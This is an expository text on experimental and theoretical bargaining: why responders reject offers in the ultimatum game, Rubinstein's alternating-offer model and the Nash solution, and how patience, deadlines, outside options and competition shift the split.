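People might also refuse because they don't want to end up with less than the proposer, even if they don't care about fairness. Spiteful and fair-minded responders would both rather see both players get nothing than accept 20 and leave the proposer 80, so the ultimatum game alone cannot distinguish them.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had the same people also play the dictator game, to tell fair-minded refusers from spiteful ones. A fair-minded refuser should split the money equally when he alone decides, and a spiteful one should keep it all. A purely selfish person would also keep it all but would never refuse a positive offer. The researchers interviewed a representative sample of 754 adults in a Spanish city at home, then repeated the study with 623 first-year students. The pie was 20 euros, and one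 participant in ten received real payment.

Among the adults, 45% refused every offer below half, compared with 19% of the students. Of the adults who did so, 70% gave half in the dictator game and 17% gave nothing, compared with 72% and 15% of the students who did so. People who gave half or nothing were more likely to refuse unequal offers than those who gave something in between. Brañas-Garza and colleagues regard refusing unequal offers while giving nothing as a clear sign of spite, but it may not always be one, since a person can resent stingy treatment without being generous himself.

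A Japanese study, *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, used a different test and found a larger group of apparently spiteful refusers. Of its 453 participants, 263 refused at least one unfair offer. Among these refusers, 144 also paid to punish people who had treated somebody else unfairly, and they behaved generously in other games. The other 119 did not pay to punish on anyone else's behalf. Overall, the refusers were no more prosocial than people who accepted every offer.

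These findings weaken the theory of *strong reciprocity*, which holds that people reward kindness and punish unfairness at their own expense, even when they have nothing to gain later. The theory treats both as parts of one preference for fairness, and its supporters often cite refusals in the ultimatum game as evidence. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* disputes that link. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) also found that a group of extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than ordinary people did.

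### Spite combined with moral reasoning

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe try to explain both kinds of refuser with one model. They keep α and add κ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents a kind of moral reasoning. A person with a high κ considers what he would receive if everyone acted as he does. He chooses an offer and a rejection threshold before he knows which role he will have. If his threshold is higher than his offer, two people like him would never reach agreement, and he counts that against the plan.

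When a person's threshold is no higher than his offer, and he values each unit of money equally, he accepts a share s if (1 − κ)s ≥ α(1 − 2s). His threshold is then

α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With κ = 0, this is Fehr and Schmidt's threshold. With α = 0.5, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 25% to 33%. But if α is 0, the threshold is 0 for any κ below 1. In this sense, spite is necessary and sufficient for refusing money, and moral reasoning only amplifies its effect.

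The result depends on what the model includes. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use "spite" for any dislike of being behind, so a fair-minded person with a positive α counts as spiteful too. Their model leaves out the wish to punish unkindness, which the experiments on intentions suggest is a major reason for refusing. The amplification is also rather mechanical, because a higher κ puts less weight on the money the responder would actually receive but keeps the full weight on his dislike of being behind, which makes him more willing to refuse.

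Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested the model on 96 participants from an earlier experiment at Tilburg University and identified three types. The first, 29% of the sample, dislikes being either ahead or behind. The model predicts that these people would give nearly 40% as dictators and refuse some small offers. Another 38% enjoy being ahead, and the model predicts that they would give nothing and refuse slightly more offers than the first type. It predicts that the remaining third would accept any offer. These types resemble the fair and spiteful refusers in the Spanish study, but the predicted thresholds average only about 3% of the pie, compared with 33% in the Spanish data. They attribute this gap partly to the Tilburg games, in which 81% of participants accepted splits as unequal as 85–15, and present the exercise as qualitative.

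### Anger and the impunity game

All of these models treat refusal as a way to get a preferred result. People might instead refuse out of anger, whether or not it achieves anything. The impunity game tests this, because refusing in that game only widens the gap between the players, so a responder who dislikes inequality, wants to punish or feels spite should accept.

Experiments disagree about how many people refuse money. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate in the impunity game was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. The paper argues that anger and moral disgust make people disregard immediate consequences, which over time gives them a reputation for not tolerating unfairness.

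Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found a much bigger difference. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game. Proposers chose between 50–50 and 80–20 without knowing which game they were in, so responders had no reason to expect worse offers in either game. Participants reported more anger in the impunity game, where they refused less. The researchers also measured facial muscle and brain activity. Frowning did not predict refusal, but a brain response linked to violated expectations did.

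Buskens and colleagues point out that some earlier studies used preset offers, which may have led responders to doubt that a real person's earnings were at stake. Their own participants played 48 games each, which may have taught them that refusing in the impunity game was pointless. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's results fall between these extremes. In their impunity game, 32% of responders set their minimum at an equal split, against 49% in the ultimatum game, but a responder who refused 3 cents lost almost nothing. Anger alone probably explains some refusals, particularly when refusing costs little, but not most of them.

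### A habit from repeated dealings

Outside the laboratory, people usually meet again, or others hear how they behaved. Someone known to accept 10 will be offered 10 next time, so refusing can lead to better offers later. Perhaps people bring this habit into the laboratory, where it no longer makes sense. Guala describes a broader version of this dispute in *Reciprocity*. Supporters of "weak" reciprocity explain cooperation by its long-term benefits, while supporters of "strong" reciprocity say that people will pay to punish others even in a single encounter.

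Refusals in anonymous single games are the main difficulty for the reputational account. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, proposers learned only their total earnings, and only after the last game, so no refusal could teach them anything or earn the responder a reputation. Responders still refused a third of unfair offers. A conscious plan to get better offers cannot explain this, though a habit could. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports that people refused unfair offers even in private, and more often in public. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* links spiteful behaviour to impatience, which suggests that some refusers are not investing in their reputation.

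People mostly accept low offers in the impunity game, where refusing does not hurt the proposer. A blind habit of refusing should operate there too. Defenders of the habit explanation can reply that refusing only ever benefited people when it hurt the other side, so they learned to refuse only then. But such a selective habit would produce nearly the same behaviour as a preference for punishing, and the reputational account would then explain where that preference came from.

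Some evolutionary models start from the fact that some mistakes lose more money than others. A responder who refuses 1 out of 10 loses 1, but a proposer whose offer of 1 is refused when 2 would have been accepted loses 8. Selection therefore eliminates stingy proposers faster than stubborn responders, and fairly generous offers may survive in a population where new strategies keep appearing.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, re-examined two well-known models of this kind, from 1995 and 2013. In both, a mutant's strategy could be anything from zero to the whole pie. The average mutant therefore demanded about half, which raised the population's average regardless of selection. In their version, where mutants resembled their parents, average offers and demands were considerably lower.

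Akdeniz and van Veelen also point out that if refusing never benefits anyone, the most common rejection threshold should be zero, and higher thresholds should be steadily rarer. But in pooled data from eight experiments, more people had thresholds between 25% and 50% than below 25%. Responders who wanted only money but sometimes made mistakes would still accept any positive offer more often than not, yet in another 11 experiments responders refused very low offers more often than they accepted them. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an adequate model must give refusal some benefit.

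Refusing low offers can benefit responders if proposers can find out what each responder will accept, because proposers then offer less to those who will accept little. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that this can happen even if the same two people never meet again. A temperament that makes someone refuse can be worth having even if each refusal loses money. A deliberate policy of refusing works similarly.

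Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, model repeated bargaining between the same two people. In each round, the proposer offers either half or very little, the responder either demands half or settles for very little, and each reacts to the other's last move. If they play only once, low offers and low demands are evolutionarily stable and fair ones are not. With repetition, fair strategies can resist unfair newcomers. In short relationships, this happens when both sides copy each other's last move, and above a critical length, when proposers copy and responders always demand half. Because the proposer copies, a responder who settles for little gets little in the next round. The model shows how fairness could survive among people who meet repeatedly, but it doesn't explain why they would still refuse a low offer from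 a stranger they will never meet again.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts make similar predictions in the ordinary ultimatum game, so only the variants can separate them. The last row gives the experimental results.

| Why he refuses | Chance makes the low offer | Refusing cannot hurt the proposer | What he gives as a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| He dislikes unequal outcomes | Refuses as before | Accepts | Half, if he strongly dislikes being ahead |
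| He punishes unkind proposers | Accepts | Accepts | No clear prediction |
| He is spiteful | Refuses as before | Accepts | Nothing |
| He acts on anger or blind habit | Refuses less, if he needs someone to blame | Refuses about as often | No clear prediction |
| Results | Much lower demands, but not zero | 6.5% refuse in one study, 30–40% in another | About 70% of strict refusers give half, and about 16% give nothing |

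The percentages come from different people and procedures, so they are not estimates of shares of a population. Still, the experiments in which chance set the offer or the proposer had limited alternatives are hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, and the dictator results suggest that refusers don't all have the same motive.

The responder's motive matters most when the proposer cannot offer half. If she can give only 20 and can prove it, a responder who punishes unkindness may well accept, but a spiteful one will refuse because the proposer still ends up with more.

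## How do counter-offers, patience and the cost of delay change the split?

In the ultimatum game a refusal ends the game, so a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. Most real bargaining continues after a refusal. A landowner who turns down 20 can propose his own price, and the builder must then decide whether to pay it. If he expects to get more that way, refusing 20 is in his interest, and the builder has to take his threat to refuse seriously even if she knows he feels no anger or spite.

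How much better he can do depends on how much each of them loses by waiting. The economist John Cross pointed out in 1969 that people who lose nothing by waiting have no reason ever to settle.

### Two rounds

Suppose the project is worth 100 if the two agree today but only 25 if they agree next month, because a competitor will have opened by then. The builder makes an offer today. If the landowner refuses, he makes a counter-offer next month, and if the builder refuses that, the project does not go ahead.

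If they bargained next month, they would play an ultimatum game over 25, with the landowner as proposer. The builder would accept almost nothing, so he would keep about 25. He therefore refuses anything below 25 today, and she offers exactly 25 and keeps 75. His threat to refuse 20 is subgame perfect because he would gain 5 by turning that offer down. His veto is now worth 25, although neither his preferences nor the project's value today has changed.

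With two rounds, the responder can reject the first offer and claim the whole second pie, so he does better the more slowly the pie shrinks. If it shrank only from 100 to 90, the proposer would have to offer him 90 and keep 10.

A third round gives the last offer back to the builder. If the pie is 100 in the first round, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, she would get all 25 in the third round. He must therefore give her 25 of the 50 in the second round, which leaves him 25, so she offers him 25 in the first. In general, the first offer equals the second pie, minus the third, plus the fourth, and so on to the last.

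### Bargaining with no last round

Backward induction starts from the last round, but many negotiations have none. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) solves the bargaining problem without one. In its model, two players take turns proposing a split until one of them accepts. Each player has a *discount factor*, δ, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one round later. If δ = 0.9, 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. A higher δ means more patience.

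Let the pie be 1, and let player 1 propose first. The players face the same possible future every time she proposes, so suppose that she always keeps a share x when she proposes, and that player 2 always keeps a share y when he does.

If player 2 refuses her offer, he proposes in the next round and keeps y, which is worth δ2 × y to him now. That is his *continuation value*, and she has no reason to offer him more. So

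x = 1 − δ2 × y

The same reasoning applies when he proposes. She can refuse and keep x a round later, so he offers her δ1 × x:

y = 1 − δ1 × x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2 × x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Neither player can improve on this. If she offers less, he refuses, because waiting is worth as much to him as the original offer. If she offers more, she keeps less than she could have.

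The argument so far assumes that the shares stay the same from round to round, but Binmore and colleagues present a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that doesn't. Let m be the smallest share that player 1 gets as first proposer in any subgame perfect equilibrium. When player 2 proposes, player 1 can refuse and get at least m a round later, which is worth δ1 × m to her now, so he can keep at most 1 − δ1 × m. If he refuses her first offer, he therefore gets at most the equivalent of δ2(1 − δ1 × m) now. He will accept anything above that, so m is at least 1 − δ2(1 − δ1 × m), which rearranges to m ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). A mirror-image argument shows that her largest equilibrium share is no more than the same number. Her smallest and largest shares are therefore equal, so there is only one equilibrium division.

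| δ of first proposer | δ of responder | First proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| any | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Two equally patient players with δ = 0.9 divide the pie almost equally, and the first proposer has a small advantage because a refusal delays the responder's share by a round. In the third and fourth rows, the difference in patience matters far more than the order of moves. The player with δ = 0.95 gets 83.3% when he goes first and 79.2% when he goes second. The last row is the same as the ultimatum game, because a responder who places no value on the next round gains nothing from a counter-offer.

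The equilibrium is also efficient, because the first offer equals what the responder could get by waiting, so he accepts it at once. But in records of bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings, only about a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended late or without a deal. Theorists usually attribute such delay to what the parties don't know about each other.

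The result depends on the pie being finely divisible. Binmore and colleagues show that if two players must split a dollar into whole cents and both have a δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Waiting a round then costs a player less than one cent, so he can credibly refuse an offer that is a cent short of what he expects. They judge that money is usually divisible enough for this not to matter.

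### Faster offers and the Nash bargaining solution

A landowner who refuses an offer need not wait a month before making his own. If the players can reply faster, each round of delay reduces the value of the deal by less, and both discount factors move towards 1. As they do, the advantage of going first disappears, but the more patient player still gets a larger share.

To see this, let r1 and r2 be the rates at which the two players' payoffs lose value over time, so that a round of length t gives δ1 = e^(−r1 × t) and δ2 = e^(−r2 × t). As t shrinks towards zero, the first proposer's share approaches

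r2 / (r1 + r2)

As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, each player's share becomes proportional to the other's impatience. If the builder's payoff loses 2% of its value a month and the landowner's loses 8%, the builder gets 80% of the pie whoever makes the first offer. For the pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.8, the more patient player's share is 83.3% when proposing first and 79.2% when the other player does, and both figures move towards 81.3%.

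This limit connects Rubinstein's model to the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the division that maximizes the product of the two bargainers' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Nash measured gains in utility, which reflects a person's attitude to risk. If both players value each unit of money equally and neither would get anything without a deal, the product is x × (100 − x), where x is the landowner's share, and it is largest at 50. If the landowner would get 20 without a deal, the product (x − 20) × (100 − x) is largest at 60, so he gets his 20 and half of the remaining 80.

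Nash derived his solution from general principles, without describing offers and replies. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models of alternating offers, one in which the players are impatient and one in which they fear that the talks will collapse. Each model has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

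In the second model, the players don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a chance p that something ends the talks for good. A bank might withdraw its loan, or the council might rezone the site. If both players get nothing when that happens, 1 − p replaces δ in Rubinstein's formula, at least for players who value each unit of money equally. A 10% risk after each refusal gives the first proposer the same 52.6% as δ = 0.9.

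Fear of risk then reduces a player's share, as impatience does in the first model. Suppose the landowner's utility is the square root of his money, so he values a guaranteed 25 as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the builder is indifferent to risk, the Nash product is √x × (100 − x), where x is the landowner's share. It is largest when the landowner gets 33.3 and the builder gets 66.7.

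According to Binmore and colleagues, the fallback in the Nash formula should also depend on which pressure dominates. If it is the cost of time, the fallback should be what the parties receive while they disagree, such as each side's income during a strike. If it is the risk of collapse, the fallback should be what they receive after the collapse. A payoff that a party could get by walking away works differently from both.

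### A fixed cost for each round

Delay sometimes costs a fixed amount, regardless of how much the parties expect to win. For example, the builder may pay interest on a loan and the landowner may pay a lawyer. Rubinstein solved this version too, and its results are much more lopsided.

Suppose each refusal costs the builder 1 and the landowner 2, and the landowner hopes to keep 50 of the 100 whenever he proposes. When the builder proposes, she need offer him only 48, since waiting would cost him 2, and she keeps 52. She will therefore refuse anything under 51 when he proposes, since waiting costs her only 1, so he can keep only 49. Starting again from 49 brings him down to 48, and repeating the reasoning lowers his share until the builder gets all 100 if she proposes first.

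If instead she loses 2 a round and he loses 1, she gets only 1 as first proposer and he gets 99, so changing each player's cost by one unit shifts almost the entire pie from one player to the other.

Under discounting, a player who expects less also loses less by waiting. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a landowner who expects 50 loses 5 by waiting a round, but one who expects 10 loses only 1, so the smaller his expected share, the less he will concede to avoid delay. A fixed lawyer's fee for each round doesn't protect him this way, because it stays the same however small his share.

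Binmore and colleagues report that if the two players' costs of delay are exactly equal, many divisions are equilibria, so the theory no longer predicts a particular split. When the cost is no more than a third of the pie, some of these equilibria involve refusals before agreement, even though both players know everything about each other. These delays can persist even when offers follow one another almost instantly. Experiments with fixed costs and no limit on the number of rounds gave the theory only limited support.

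### Shrinking pies in the laboratory

Experimenters usually imitate the cost of delay by reducing the money after each refusal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985), in *Testing Noncooperative Bargaining Theory*, were the first to do this. Their pie was 100 pence in the first round and 25 pence in the second, so a selfish proposer should offer about 25. The most common offer in the first game was half. When the responders then became first proposers in the same game, their most common offer was just under 25.

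According to Güth and Kocher, the three concluded that backward induction with selfish players predicts behaviour reasonably well once players have learned a little, except in the one-round ultimatum game. The instructions may have contributed to this result, since they told participants they would be doing the experimenters a favour by trying to maximize their winnings.

Güth and Reinhard Tietz replied by testing more extreme games. In theory, the responder should have received 10% when the second pie was a tenth of the first, and the first proposer should have kept only 10% when it was nine tenths. Güth and Kocher report that no pair divided the money this way. First proposers almost never accepted that they should take the smaller share. The 75–25 prediction may have succeeded for Binmore, Shaked and Sutton partly because people find that split acceptable.

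In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel confirmed that people do not simply split the pie equally in a two-round game, but they got different results in longer games. In their published results (1988), the first pie was always 5 dollars, and they chose the later pies so that the theory always predicted a first offer of 1.25 dollars.

| Rounds | Pies in successive rounds (dollars) | Predicted first offer | Most common first offer, roughly |
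|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00, 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.00, 2.50, 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 5.00, 1.70, 0.58, 0.20, 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.70 |

The most common offer in every game equalled the size of the second-round pie. The players behaved as if the second round were the last, in which the responder could take everything. That assumption is correct in a two-round game, so the theory's success there may have been a coincidence.

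Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, varied the two players' discount factors separately. The players divided 100 chips in each round, but the chips lost value after a refusal, sometimes faster for one player than for the other. The theory had little predictive power. First proposers did better than responders whether or not the theory predicted an advantage for them.

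In Ochs and Roth's experiments, responders refused about 16% of first offers, and in about four out of five of these cases they then asked for less money than they had just turned down. For example, suppose a responder whose chips keep 40% of their value refuses 30 of 100 chips and demands 60 in the next round. Those 60 chips are worth only 24 of the original ones, so he would lose 6 even if the proposer accepted. But if her chips shrink at the same rate, her payoff would fall from 70 to 16. Ochs and Roth concluded that the bargainers cared about more than money, and they found the same pattern when they reanalyzed earlier experiments. These refusals resemble those in the ultimatum game, and the right to make a counter-offer hadn't removed the motives behind them.

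In Oslo and Copenhagen, 150 students later played three of Ochs and Roth's games, with 50 students in each game and ten matches per student.

| Rounds | Value that chips keep after each refusal (proposer, responder) | Predicted first offer (%) | Average first offer (%) | First offers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60%, 40% | 40 | 42.3 | 12 |
| 2 | 60%, 60% | 60 | 45.4 | 23 |
| 3 | 60%, 40% | 16 | 43.4 | 13 |

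The predicted offers range from 16% to 60%, but the average actual offers differ by only about 3 percentage points. The first prediction looks accurate only because it happens to be close to what people offer anyway.

### Do people look ahead?

Players may get these results because they work the game out correctly and then choose a fairer division, or because they never work it out. Offers alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, also recorded what players looked at. The computer hid the size of each round's pie in a box that opened only when the player moved the mouse over it. Anyone who solves the game by backward induction must look at the last pie before deciding on the first offer.

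Most players did not search in this way. According to Güth and Kocher's summary, players made their early offers without first looking up the later pies.

The experiment also separated the two explanations. The equilibrium offer was $1.25, and an equal split was $2.50. Players offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to computer opponents that they knew would play the selfish equilibrium strategy, where they had no need to be fair. After the experimenters taught them backward induction, they offered the computer $1.22. Removing the human opponent reduced the offer by $0.27, and teaching the method reduced it by another $0.62. Limited reasoning therefore accounted for most of the gap between the average offer to people and the equilibrium offer, and concern for the other person or fear of a refusal accounted for a smaller part.

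*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) varied the difficulty of the game by having groups of three divide a prize by majority vote in games of one, two or three rounds. The proposer needs only one other vote, so in theory she buys the vote of whichever partner expects less if the proposal fails and gives the third player nothing. With one round, that expectation is the player's payoff if nobody agrees, but with more rounds he has to work out what later proposers would do.

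At the California Institute of Technology, proposers who bought a single weak partner's vote kept 77% of the prize on average in the one-round game, and only 9% of these offers split the money equally between the two. In three-round games, proposers kept just over half, and 62% of the offers were equal splits. At the University of California at Irvine, where students have lower average scores in mathematics, the proposer's share fell from 70% in the one-round game to 52% in three-round games, and equal splits rose from 12% to as much as 90%.

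Voters were also less willing to support unequal proposals in the three-round games than in the one-round games, where how fairly a proposal divided the prize had no detectable effect on votes. Agranov and colleagues conclude that proposers who offered equal splits in the three-round games were responding sensibly to these voters. Half is a safe demand and a safe offer when people cannot tell how strong their position is. Nobody in these games had a veto, and most proposers left one player with nothing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to unanimous bargaining. But the experiment makes it harder to attribute every equal split to a taste for fairness, which would also have appeared in the one-round games.

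With experience, players move toward the theory's prediction but don't always reach it. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome of an experiment with unequal discount factors. Players' opening proposals usually moved away from their previous agreement in the direction that would pay them more in the short run. To explain how far the proposals moved, the model also had to include a tendency to refuse unequal offers.

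### Does real patience help?

When an experiment represents delay by shrinking the pie on a screen, the responder calculates the cost of delay but doesn't have to wait, as he would in life. In a 2001 experiment by Paola Manzini, players who agreed in the first round were paid the next day, and those who agreed in the second were paid a month later. Manzini had measured each player's impatience beforehand and told the first proposers how impatient their opponents were, but the proposers' offers were almost unrelated to this information.

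Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, randomly assigned payment delays instead of measuring players' patience. Players bargained in one session, making alternating offers, with a 25% chance that the game would end after each refusal. Each refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both knew this. The player with the one-week delay should therefore have had more bargaining power, regardless of the two players' personal traits.

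Weekly players got more, but on average by less than 3.5% of the pie. About half of all first proposals were equal splits, and responders accepted nearly three quarters of first proposals.

The advantage also depended on whether anyone could be paid immediately. When every payment was delayed by an extra week, the weekly players no longer had a significant advantage. In another treatment, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player also had an extra week's wait from the start. With a constant discount factor, this extra week should make no difference, because it scales all of that player's possible payoffs equally. Yet the player with the extra wait did better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to *present bias*, an especially strong preference for having money now over having it soon. In their explanation, the player who could be paid today was keen to settle, and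 the opponent took advantage of this.

Patience gives bargainers some power, but much less than Rubinstein's formula implies. The laboratory payments were small, and people were so drawn to an equal split that other factors had little effect.

### Deadlines

A deadline turns the last round into an ultimatum game, so in theory it favours whoever makes the final offer. The advantage is smaller when more of the pie's value is lost to delay before that round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 for both players and ten rounds, the first-round responder makes the last offer and gets about 66% of the pie in a first-round agreement. With eleven rounds, the first proposer makes the last offer and the responder gets about 31%. With fifty or fifty-one rounds, the responder gets about 47%, close to the share with no deadline. If the players did not discount later payoffs, the one with the last offer would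 take everything, however distant the deadline.

The students in Oslo and Copenhagen ignored this. The first and third games in the table above differ only in whether they have two rounds or three. A third round gives the last offer to the first proposer instead of the responder, which lowers the predicted first offer from 40% to 16%, but the average offer rose slightly, from 42.3% to 43.4%.

People take into account whether waiting will enlarge or shrink the pie. Güth and Kocher describe experiments from 1993 in which the pie grew in some rounds and shrank in others. Participants usually tried to agree in the round when it was largest.

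When bargaining has no fixed order of offers, neither player has the last move. Thomas Schelling argued that if two people can talk until a set moment, there must be a final instant at which each has to commit to a demand without hearing the other's reply. Neither can then issue an ultimatum, and their demands may be incompatible. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports experiments in which participants exchanged messages freely until time ran out. A large share of their agreements came in the last few seconds. Waiting carried no penalty until then, so a player who conceded early gave something up and gained nothing in return. Some pairs waited too long and ended with no agreement.

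## How do fallbacks and competition change the value of a refusal?

In most of these experiments, a pair that failed to agree got nothing, but a landowner whose talks with a builder fail still has his land. He might rent it to a farmer while the talks last, or sell it to another buyer and end them. Suppose that the rent would be worth 30 to him today if it went on forever, and that the other buyer would also pay 30. The builder's project yields 100, and the rent stops once the project begins. If the landowner and the builder are equally patient and can answer each other quickly, the rent raises the landowner's share from about 50 to about 65, but the other buyer's offer doesn't raise it.

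The rent is a fallback, because he would receive it if he and the builder never agreed. The sale is an *outside option*, a payoff he can take only by leaving the talks for good.

### Income while the talks go on

Suppose both have a discount factor of δ = 0.9. A rent worth 30 in total then brings in the equivalent of 3 each round. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, let x be what the builder keeps when she proposes and y what the landowner keeps when he does. If he refuses her offer, he collects 3 and then gets y a round later, so she must offer him 3 + 0.9y:

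x = 100 − 3 − 0.9y

She has no income while she waits, so he need offer her only 0.9x:

y = 100 − 0.9x

The solution is x = 36.8, which leaves him 63.2 when she proposes. With any common discount factor δ, x is 70 / (1 + δ), which approaches 35 as the time between offers shrinks. His share then approaches 65, as in the Nash bargaining solution, where he gets his 30 plus half of the remaining 70. If the builder also had an income worth 30 during the talks, each would get 30 plus half of the remaining 40, so they would again split the total equally.

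The rent helps him because he collects it merely by refusing. He doesn't have to threaten anything that he would regret doing.

### Leaving for good

The other buyer pays the landowner nothing while he bargains with the builder. If he refuses the builder's offer and keeps bargaining, he is in the same position as a landowner with no other buyer, and he can expect about 50. Selling to the other buyer for 30 would leave him 20 worse off, so the builder can ignore a threat to do so.

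A buyer who would pay 60 changes the outcome, because the landowner would rather sell to that buyer than settle for 50 from the builder. The builder has to match the 60 but need not exceed it. If the landowner refused 60 and made a proposal in the next round, he would have to leave the builder 0.9 × 40 = 36, since she could otherwise wait and keep 40 a round later. He would get 64, which is worth only 57.6 now, so he accepts 60.

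According to the *outside-option principle*, an outside option affects the division only if it is worth more than its holder would get by bargaining without it. The table shows the landowner's share when both sides are patient.

| Value of what he can get elsewhere | His share if he receives it during the talks | His share if he must leave to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
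| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Economists had often treated outside options as fallbacks in the Nash formula, which gives the middle column in both cases. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested that practice against the strategic prediction that an outside option has no effect unless a bargainer would actually take it. The strategic prediction performed well by comparison.

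By this reasoning, a landowner who already has a buyer at 30 gains nothing by finding one at 45, and any money he spends on the search is wasted. Finding one at 55 would pay, at least if the builder doesn't resent the search. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a seller who could invest in an outside option to improve his position against a buyer. Selfish players should invest, but the buyer may see the investment as opportunistic and become less generous. The results broadly supported this concern.

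### When the principle fails

Whether the outside option principle holds depends on who may leave and when. In *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, Cunyat (1998) compares several models and finds that the principle holds, and the equilibrium is unique, when a party can leave only in reply to the other's offer. The proposer then always has a chance to match the outside option before the responder takes it.

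In a 1995 model by Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics, the proposer may also walk out after a refusal, which turns every offer into a possible ultimatum. Suppose the builder could earn 10 elsewhere and the landowner 30. She offers him 30 and says that she will leave if he refuses. If she expects him to do the same to her in the next round, staying would get her only 10 later, and she would rather take 10 elsewhere now, so her threat is credible. If both expect an ordinary negotiation in which she would get about half, her threat is not credible. Each expectation supports an equilibrium, so the model no longer predicts one division. Cunyat notes that even outside options worth zero have this effect.

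Outside options can also change during the talks. In a 1997 model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, each offer improves the other side's outside option. A generous early offer would give the other side a reason to leave, so the parties begin with offers that aren't serious and reach agreement late.

The principle also fails when something other than a party's own choice could end the talks, such as a bank withdrawing its loan. If the landowner would get 30 after such a collapse, his share is again about 65, because he may receive the 30 without choosing to leave.

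### When someone else can take the refuser's place

A builder who can reach her site by two roads, each crossing a different landowner's property, has an outside option against each landowner. If one refuses, she can go to the other and lose nothing, so a refusal gives a landowner bargaining power only if she cannot replace him. *Equity and bargaining power in ultimatum games* (Rodriguez-Lara, 2016) gives an example from Spanish football. Real Madrid and Barcelona together took about half of the league's television money, and they had threatened to leave for a competition with other European clubs. Broadcasters mainly wanted their matches, so the league could not replace them.

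Roth, Zamir and their colleagues tested extreme competition in a market game they ran alongside their four-city ultimatum game. Nine proposers each made an offer to one responder, who had to take the highest. The responder got nearly the whole pie.

Because the experiment had nine competitors, it could not show how much a single rival matters. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr therefore compared the ordinary game with versions that had one extra responder, four extra responders or one extra proposer, using 238 students in Zurich (*Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, 2008). Each session lasted 20 rounds, with players randomly rematched each round. When several responders accepted the same offer, the computer picked one to receive it, and the others got nothing.

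| Players | Responder's average share of the pie | Prediction if everyone is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 42% | 0 or 1% |
| One proposer, two responders | about 20% | 0 or 1% |
| One proposer, five responders | 12–14% | 0 or 1% |
| Two proposers, one responder | about 75% | at least 98% |

Adding a second responder roughly halved the responder's share. Each responder's expected earnings fell further, because when both accepted an offer of 20, each had only an even chance of getting it.

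The standard theory predicts that competition among responders has no effect, since a selfish responder already gets next to nothing. Fischbacher and colleagues argue that fair-minded responders lose so much partly because an offer fails only if every responder refuses it. If half of all responders refuse anything under 30, an offer of 20 fails half the time with one responder, a quarter of the time with two and about 3% of the time with five.

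The second concerns what responders expect of each other. In the ordinary game, a responder who refuses 20 leaves the proposer with nothing. When he has rivals and expects one of them to accept, refusing still leaves the proposer with 80 and puts the responder behind both of them, so he may as well accept for a chance at the 20. The experimenters asked responders what they thought their rivals would do, and these expectations explained most of the change in their behaviour.

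Mistakes cannot explain why responders in Zurich refused less often when they had a rival. A selfish responder who accidentally refuses an offer of 20 loses 20 in the ordinary game, but only 10 on average if a rival is also accepting. Less costly mistakes should be more common, so competition would make him refuse more often. Mistakes do help to explain why two competing proposers didn't give everything away. If both offer 97, each earns 1.5 on average, and either could earn 2 for certain by offering 98. But a proposer who thinks her rival may carelessly offer much less has no reason to bid so high.

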